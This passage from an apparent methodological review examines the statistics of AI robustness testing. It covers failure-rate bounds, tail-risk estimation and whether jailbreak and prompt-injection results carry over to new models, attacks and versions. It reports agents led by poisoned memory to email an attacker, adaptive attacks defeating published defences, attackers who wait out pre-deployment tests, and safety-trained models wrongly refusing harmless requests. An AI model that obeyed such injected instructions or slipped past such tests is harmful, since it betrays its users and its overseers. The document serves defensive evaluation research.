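With AdvBench's 520 prompts, it is much harder to compare two systems with low failure rates than to bound the failure rate of one. A system that fails 1% of the time will average 5.2 failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time will average 2.6. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is larger than the expected gap of 2.6, so the test usually can't show which system is better. Bounding one system only requires comparing a single count with a fixed standard, and zero failures would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1%.

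However, a test suite large enough to bound a failure rate may still be too small for a good system to pass reliably. If the standard is no failures on 299 prompts, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, passes only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate below about 0.075%, roughly a thirteenth of the limit. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the upper bound below 1%. For example, one failure in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.91%.

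### Attacks that also succeed against acceptable systems

An attack that nearly always works sounds like a demanding test, but its result is informative only if the attack works less often on acceptable systems. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that an attack campaign succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and q₀ for the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

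Λ₀ = ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

and if a single campaign succeeds, the ratio is q₁/q₀.

Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of systems with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. One success then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by nine, and one failure divides them by nine. A second campaign could have the same 90% success rate against systems with elevated risk but also succeed against 85% of acceptable ones. Its success would raise the odds by only 6%, and its failure would cut them by a third. Five independent failures of the second campaign would divide the odds by 7.6, which is less than the effect of one failure of the first.

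A good adaptive campaign can therefore replace many benchmark prompts. Kaur calculates that if the elevated failure rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to match the evidence from one unsuccessful run of the first campaign.

To estimate q₁, a team has to run the campaign on a reference model it knows is vulnerable. Developers often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires systems the team already knows are acceptable.

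Repeating a campaign may also provide less evidence than the formula implies. A q₁ of 90% could mean that each campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against any vulnerable system, or that the campaign always succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and never against the rest. In the second case, five failed campaigns against one system are no more informative than one.

### Base rates, scoring rules and adaptive attackers

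All these results assume independent trials. Correlated prompts make a clean result more likely, so the true upper bound is higher than the formula gives. Unlike the upper bound, the likelihood ratio also depends on an assumed elevated rate. Nobody has measured that rate for most serious harms, and Kaur says that published estimates for leading models are sparse.

The results also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures raises p, which can make failures common enough to test for when the original harm was too rare. A clean result then applies to the broader category. It shows that borderline answers are rare, but a team that wants to draw conclusions about the most serious answers still has to know how the two are related.

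Adaptive attackers undermine the assumption that p is constant. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on attempt 500 than on attempt 1, so early failures are weak evidence about later attempts. Singh proves that no test that ends before deployment can by itself rule out an attacker who stays inactive until it ends.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A deployed chatbot may answer billions of prompts, so failures too rare to show up in any practical test could still happen every day. Some researchers therefore estimate the probability of failure on each prompt instead of recording only whether it failed.

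Testing one answer per prompt can miss failures that repeated sampling would find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% produced at least one. An automated judge graded the answers, and over 10,000 answers per request, even a 0.01% false-positive rate would flag 63% of requests by mistake. The judge's false-positive rate was probably lower than that on at least one model, Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests.

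Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability that the original model gives this answer) / (probability that the altered model gives it)

If the altered model gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all answers, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure probability. With 500 answers, the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no failures 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

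Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a reworded version. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment. They measure the probability P of a bad output on each prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises with P. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores

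ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. This implies that −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of failure and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln P falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 0.56% chance, and one in a million at least 5.4%.

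Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. In their tests of misuse, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates may only waste effort, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

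The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60, although the simulated deployment had only 2,050 prompts.

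Rare kinds of prompts are one possible cause. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum made an especially strong type of attack 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts misses that type about 87% of the time, and the line then describes only the weaker attacks. The rule of three therefore still limits extrapolation. A test of 1,000 prompts has at least a 5% chance of missing any given kind that makes up less than 0.3% of prompts, and a deployment of a million prompts could contain thousands of that kind.

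Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, into 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so almost every request would have appeared in both parts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model guards a password, and a gentler version of the training reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

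### Forecasts for more attempts

Other forecasts keep the prompts fixed and extrapolate the number of attempts on each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If n attempts on each prompt leave some share of the prompts unbroken, the share left after a larger number N is approximately

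(share unbroken after n) × (n/N)^c

where c is a constant that they estimate from the data. If 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and c is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that c is constant. In Biroli's model, which fitted data from five open-weight models with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, c rises slowly with the number of attempts. If this is right, a forecast that holds c fixed would overestimate how many prompts survive a very long attack, which is the more dangerous error for a defender. Both methods assume that attempts are independent, so neither covers attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

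Both also assume that every prompt has some chance of success, so they predict that every prompt will succeed given enough attempts. This assumption is untestable with the data, because a prompt that can never succeed looks the same as one that succeeds very rarely. Biroli treats a prompt that never succeeded as having an unknown low probability of success instead of dropping it from the analysis. After 100 failed attempts, that probability could still be as high as 3%.

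## Whether robustness results hold in new settings

More data from one setting can't show what happens in another, so researchers have to test the new setting. Several have repeated a robustness test after changing the task, the attacker, the model, the prompts or the date. Some results barely changed, and others reversed. A larger sample in the original setting would only occasionally have shown which would happen.

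### A different request to the same agent

*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the study of attacks on AI agents' memory, contains one of the sharpest reversals. The study counted an attack as successful if the agent emailed the attacker. When the user's final request was to draft a status email, the attack failed in all 40 runs against each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a follow-up, the final request supplied the email's contents and asked the agent to draft and send it. The attack then succeeded in 20 of 20 runs against GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 against GPT-5.6-sol and 6 of 20 against Haiku 4.5.

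The upper bound for 0 of 40, about 7%, was correct for the original request, and more runs with that request would mostly have lowered it. But the original logs already showed that the three agents had sent only one email in 120 runs, and it went to the right person. The team therefore had a sample of one, not 120, for judging whether an agent that sends an email will copy in the attacker. In the follow-up, the agents sent email in 57 of 60 runs.

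A much larger sample might have exposed the problem in GPT-5.6-sol, which sent an email in one of its 40 original runs. If a quarter of such emails also went to the attacker, as in the follow-up, the team would have needed almost 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one successful attack. When the team changed the request instead, they found the problem in 20 runs.

The follow-up was exploratory, and the author wrote the new request after seeing the first results. The new request added both the supplied contents and the instruction to send, so the follow-up can't show which one made the difference. The new runs also took place a day or two later, and companies can change a hosted model without notice. GPT-5.1, which served as a check, emailed the attacker in every run under both requests.

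An earlier version of the experiment gave an even more reassuring result, but the document carrying the attack was missing from the collection that the agents searched. The attack failed in all 210 runs across 21 models, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on its success rate. With the document in place, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant emailed the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs. More runs of the faulty test would not have revealed the problem, but trying it on a model already known to be vulnerable would have done so almost immediately.

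With GPT-5.5, the problem was sample size. The attack failed in all of its first 10 runs, then succeeded in 8 of the next 30 with the same request and software. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and if the true rate were 20%, they would occur about one time in nine. The second batch ran a day later, so the model may have changed, but the difference between the two days was not significant (p = 0.17). Chance is enough to explain the results, and running the attack more times was the right remedy.

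### The same model in a different software session

The study's main experiment had enough power to detect only near-total effects, despite its 5,040 runs. It covered nine open-weight models under seven conditions (six defences and no defence), with and without an attack, for 40 runs per combination. Ten of the 108 planned comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 40 runs in each cell were nearly identical because the models ran at a temperature of zero, so the repeats mainly measured whether a result was stable within one software session. Results could differ completely between sessions. Under the most effective defence, the attack on Qwen-3-32B failed in all 40 runs in April, succeeded in all 40 in June, and failed in all seven runs of a fresh repeat. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for the difference between April and June, but nobody has identified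 what changed.

One of the ten significant comparisons had a similar problem. Stricter instructions appeared to cut attack success on Qwen-3.5-122B from 100% to 0%, but the 100% did not reproduce on a freshly started machine. Increasing the original session from 40 runs to 400 would have produced the same result, but a few restarts could have revealed the instability. The paper excludes these cells from its main conclusions and proposes that future work report a defence effect only if the undefended model proves vulnerable again in an independent session.

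### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most tests of defences use a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack method that is not adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

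The cleanest comparisons involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for a user. Nasr and colleagues first tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, against a benchmark's fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. On the same benchmark, their adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a third defence, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. They also tested four detectors, and the most resistant, PIGuard, still let through 71% of attacks.

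Running more of the fixed attacks would not have helped predict any of this. The 1% was an accurate measurement of how often those attacks work, and a list ten times as long would have confirmed it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the same history in image classification, where later tests broke most of the improvised defences of the past decade. Those tests often used standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out, so the original researchers could have found many of the failures themselves by trying more kinds of attack on the images they already had.

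For the adapted rates, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks had access to a detector's confidence score. They did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, and they acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Because they checked the successful attacks by hand, judge errors are less of a concern than usual.

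A stronger attack can still exceed the success rate of an adapted one. Against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

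### A defence that helps against one attack and hurts against another

Changing the attack can even reverse the direction of an effect. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. Both were tested with three attacks: the request-rewriting attack PAIR, the string-searching attack GCG and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. Each attack had ten steps per request, and the table shows the share of requests on which it succeeded.

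| Attack | HarmBench, without and with safety training | JailbreakBench, without and with safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 98% and 75% | 96% and 74% |
| Templates | 86% and 83% | 83% and 84% |
| GCG | 36% and 67% | 28% and 63% |

Suppose a team had tested only PAIR on HarmBench's 200 requests. The fall from 98% to 75% has a Cohen's h of 0.76 and, by the two-arm formula, z ≈ 7.6. Power calculated from the lower confidence limit would still be above 99.9%. The team would have had strong evidence that safety training makes PAIR less effective, but would not have learned that the same training makes GCG almost twice as effective.

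Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds. The pattern was nearly the same on both benchmarks, so the result carried over to new requests but not to new attacks. A team could therefore have learned more by running 50 requests under each attack than 200 under one.

### Training that carries over to new attacks

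Defences sometimes work well against attacks that their designers did not use. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Their largest series of models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They trained the models on messages with a GCG string added at the end. With enough rounds of this training, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against models of every size.

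They then changed the attack in several ways. BEAST, a weaker method of finding a string to add at the end, also did much worse against the trained models at every size, and the protection against BEAST was roughly proportional to the protection against GCG. This protection might not have carried over, because the two methods search for strings differently.

Training models on a weak attack protected them much less against a strong one. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings and tested them with GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less from the same training.

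They also moved the GCG string, which had always been at the end of the message during training. When it came 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected. After training, models of every size had done well in the original test, where the string was at the end. Testing them on thousands more such messages would not have shown how they would respond when the string moved.

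Sample size still matters for the last result. Howe and colleagues tested only one training seed because the attack takes much more compute when the string is placed at the start. More seeds would show whether the failure is typical, but only if they were tested in the new setting.

The choice of training attacks also affected transfer in *CHASE* (2026), which trained a language model to resist jailbreaks. *CHASE* used the same training procedure on two sets of attacks, one from PAIR alone and the other from an attacker model that had learned its own ways of rewriting requests. The PAIR-trained defender resisted PAIR well but did much worse against other kinds of attack. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the other defender. *CHASE* attributes the difference to the attacks its attacker model discovered. But attacks from a single method are probably also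 less varied, so any sufficiently varied set might have done as well.

### Different models under the same attack

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, repeated a jailbreak study on new models. The TEMPEST attack holds several conversations with a chatbot at once and continues the most promising ones. The original study reported success rates of 97% on GPT-4, 100% on GPT-3.5-turbo and 97% on Llama-3.1-70B. Young tested the attack on ten models, with 100 harmful requests each. It succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time on six of them, so the result extends beyond the original three models. On the other four, the success rates were 78%, 73%, 55% and 42%.

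Treating the three original models as a random sample, as in the earlier four-model example, would not have helped much. Their rates differ so little that the 95% prediction interval for another model starts at about 89%. Four of Young's ten models fell below that bound, the lowest by 47 points. The calculation failed because three similar results from models of the same period gave little information about how much later models would vary.

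Testing more models would probably have revealed the resistant group, but sending more requests to each model couldn't have. If a team picked three of Young's ten models at random, the chance that all three came from the highly vulnerable group would be one in six. With six models, the chance would fall to one in 210.

Besides testing different target models, Young used DeepSeek V3.1 instead of GPT-4 to write the attacks and allowed six parallel conversations instead of five. DeepSeek V3.1 was also the main judge. Its labels matched a second judge's on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations, and it labeled 42 more of them harmful. That net excess, about 8% of the sample, is too small to explain the differences between models unless the errors were concentrated in a few models.

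The best-controlled comparison is between two versions of Kimi K2, which faced the same attacker and judge. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests against the standard version and 42% against the version that reasons at length before answering. Young attributes the 55-point difference to the reasoning, which is plausible, but the two versions may also differ in training, and this is only one pair. Young also cites other studies in which reasoning made models easier to attack.

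### Defences moved to different models

A defence's effect can depend just as heavily on the model. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* tested a few sentences added to an agent's standing instructions, telling it not to act on email rules retrieved from memory. Without these sentences, the attack succeeded in all 50 runs on each of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. With them, it failed in all 50 runs on GPT-5.1 but still succeeded in all 50 on GPT-4.1-mini. Testing either model alone would have been misleading about whether such instructions work, because they had a large, highly significant effect on GPT-5.1 and no observed effect on GPT-4.1-mini.

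The most effective defence in that study's main experiment removed the agent's tool for recalling stored facts. It stopped every attack on eight of the nine locally run models. On three other models, hosted by Amazon, the attack got past the same defence in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs each.

Sometimes an effect has the same direction in a new setting but a different size. *AEGIS* (2025) describes an automated method for improving a prompt that tells a model how to detect prompt injections. The researchers tuned the prompt on GPT-4.1-mini and used it unchanged on three other models. The table shows the share of attacks each model detected.

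| Model | Starting prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% | 4.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% | 2.7 |

All four models improved, and on the log-odds scale the three new models kept between two thirds and five sixths of the original gain. A researcher could reasonably say that the tuning transferred, but a company that deployed the prompt on GPT-4.1-nano because of the 84% result would miss 85% of attacks. The missing information was the starting prompt's detection rate on each new model, which more tests on GPT-4.1-mini could not provide.

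*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found much better transfer. It tested combinations of defences on two old chatbots, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and selected the ones to recommend. It then tested three of these on two small, much newer models, using 200 harmful requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original set. Averaged over five attacks, the combinations cut attack success by 90% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 85% to 96% on Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. However, the models also wrongly refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of harmless requests, compared with none before.

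The original data gave no more sign of this success than of the failures above. Ten times as many tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 would have given better estimates for those two models, but the researchers would still have had to test the newer models to learn that the defences worked there. The original results did help narrow a large number of possible combinations to a few worth testing again.

### The same models on different requests

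Changing the harmful requests usually made less difference in *Risk Under Pressure*. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their experiments on HarmBench and repeated them on JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests and a different set of harm categories. They looked most closely at Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows how often the template attack succeeded at each stage.

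| Training stage of Tulu 3 | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any safety or instruction training | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 50% | 51% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 67% | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 90% | 88% |

On both benchmarks, the model was most robust after the first of these stages and lost much of that robustness later. PAIR and GCG also succeeded least often after the first stage. Across models, the rankings by attack success rate were almost identical on the two benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). These correlations somewhat overstate how well the rankings carry over to a new benchmark, because some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench.

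One result did change. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used GCG to find strings that broke a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and then tried the strings on the larger Qwen3-8B. GCG succeeded on 99% of HarmBench requests and 98% of JailbreakBench requests on the small model. The same strings succeeded on only 15% and 6% on the larger model, so the success rate there was 2.5 times as high on HarmBench as on JailbreakBench. The near-perfect rates on the small model did not indicate that success would drop so much, or that it would drop more on JailbreakBench.

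If each request counts as one trial, 15% of 200 requests and 6% of 100 differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so luck in the choice of requests may account for part of the gap. Estimating the gap better would take more requests from both benchmarks, not just HarmBench, because the attacks succeeded in different categories on the two. A breakdown by category would at least have shown readers that the overall rate depends on the mix of categories.

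### Later versions of the same model

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish, so readers often want to know whether a result still holds for the current version. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended) tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on resistance to jailbreaks, accuracy on classification questions with adversarial wording, and the ability to reject a plausible false answer. Newer versions were not consistently more robust.

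The middle of three successive GPT-3.5 versions resisted jailbreaks best but did worst on classification. When Liu and colleagues altered the instructions for a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the middle version's accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 55.6% and 43.0% for the other two. But its accuracy was only 18.9% even with normal instructions, and Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format. Much of its apparent weakness therefore had little to do with attacks. The newest version of GPT-4o was generally better than earlier ones against jailbreaks but no better on classification.

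*Injection-Execution Dissociation* also found no steady trend under its original request to draft an email. The attack succeeded in 10 of 10 runs against GPT-4.1, 1 of 10 against GPT-5, 10 of 10 against GPT-5.1 and 5 of 10 against GPT-5.2. Ten runs per model were enough to show that GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-5 (p ≈ 0.0001). A thousand runs on GPT-5 would have measured its rate almost exactly, but that rate would still have been a poor prediction for GPT-5.1.

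A model can also change while its name stays the same. Liu and colleagues repeated their classification tests every week from late January 2024 under the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo". Between 12 and 19 February, accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on another, with and without adversarial wording. OpenAI had switched the name from a June 2023 version to a January 2024 version on 16 February. Small weekly tests detected the change, whereas a single very large test in the first week of February would have given a precise result that was out of date two weeks later. GPT-4's results changed very little over the same weekly tests, so its earlier results remained a good guide throughout.
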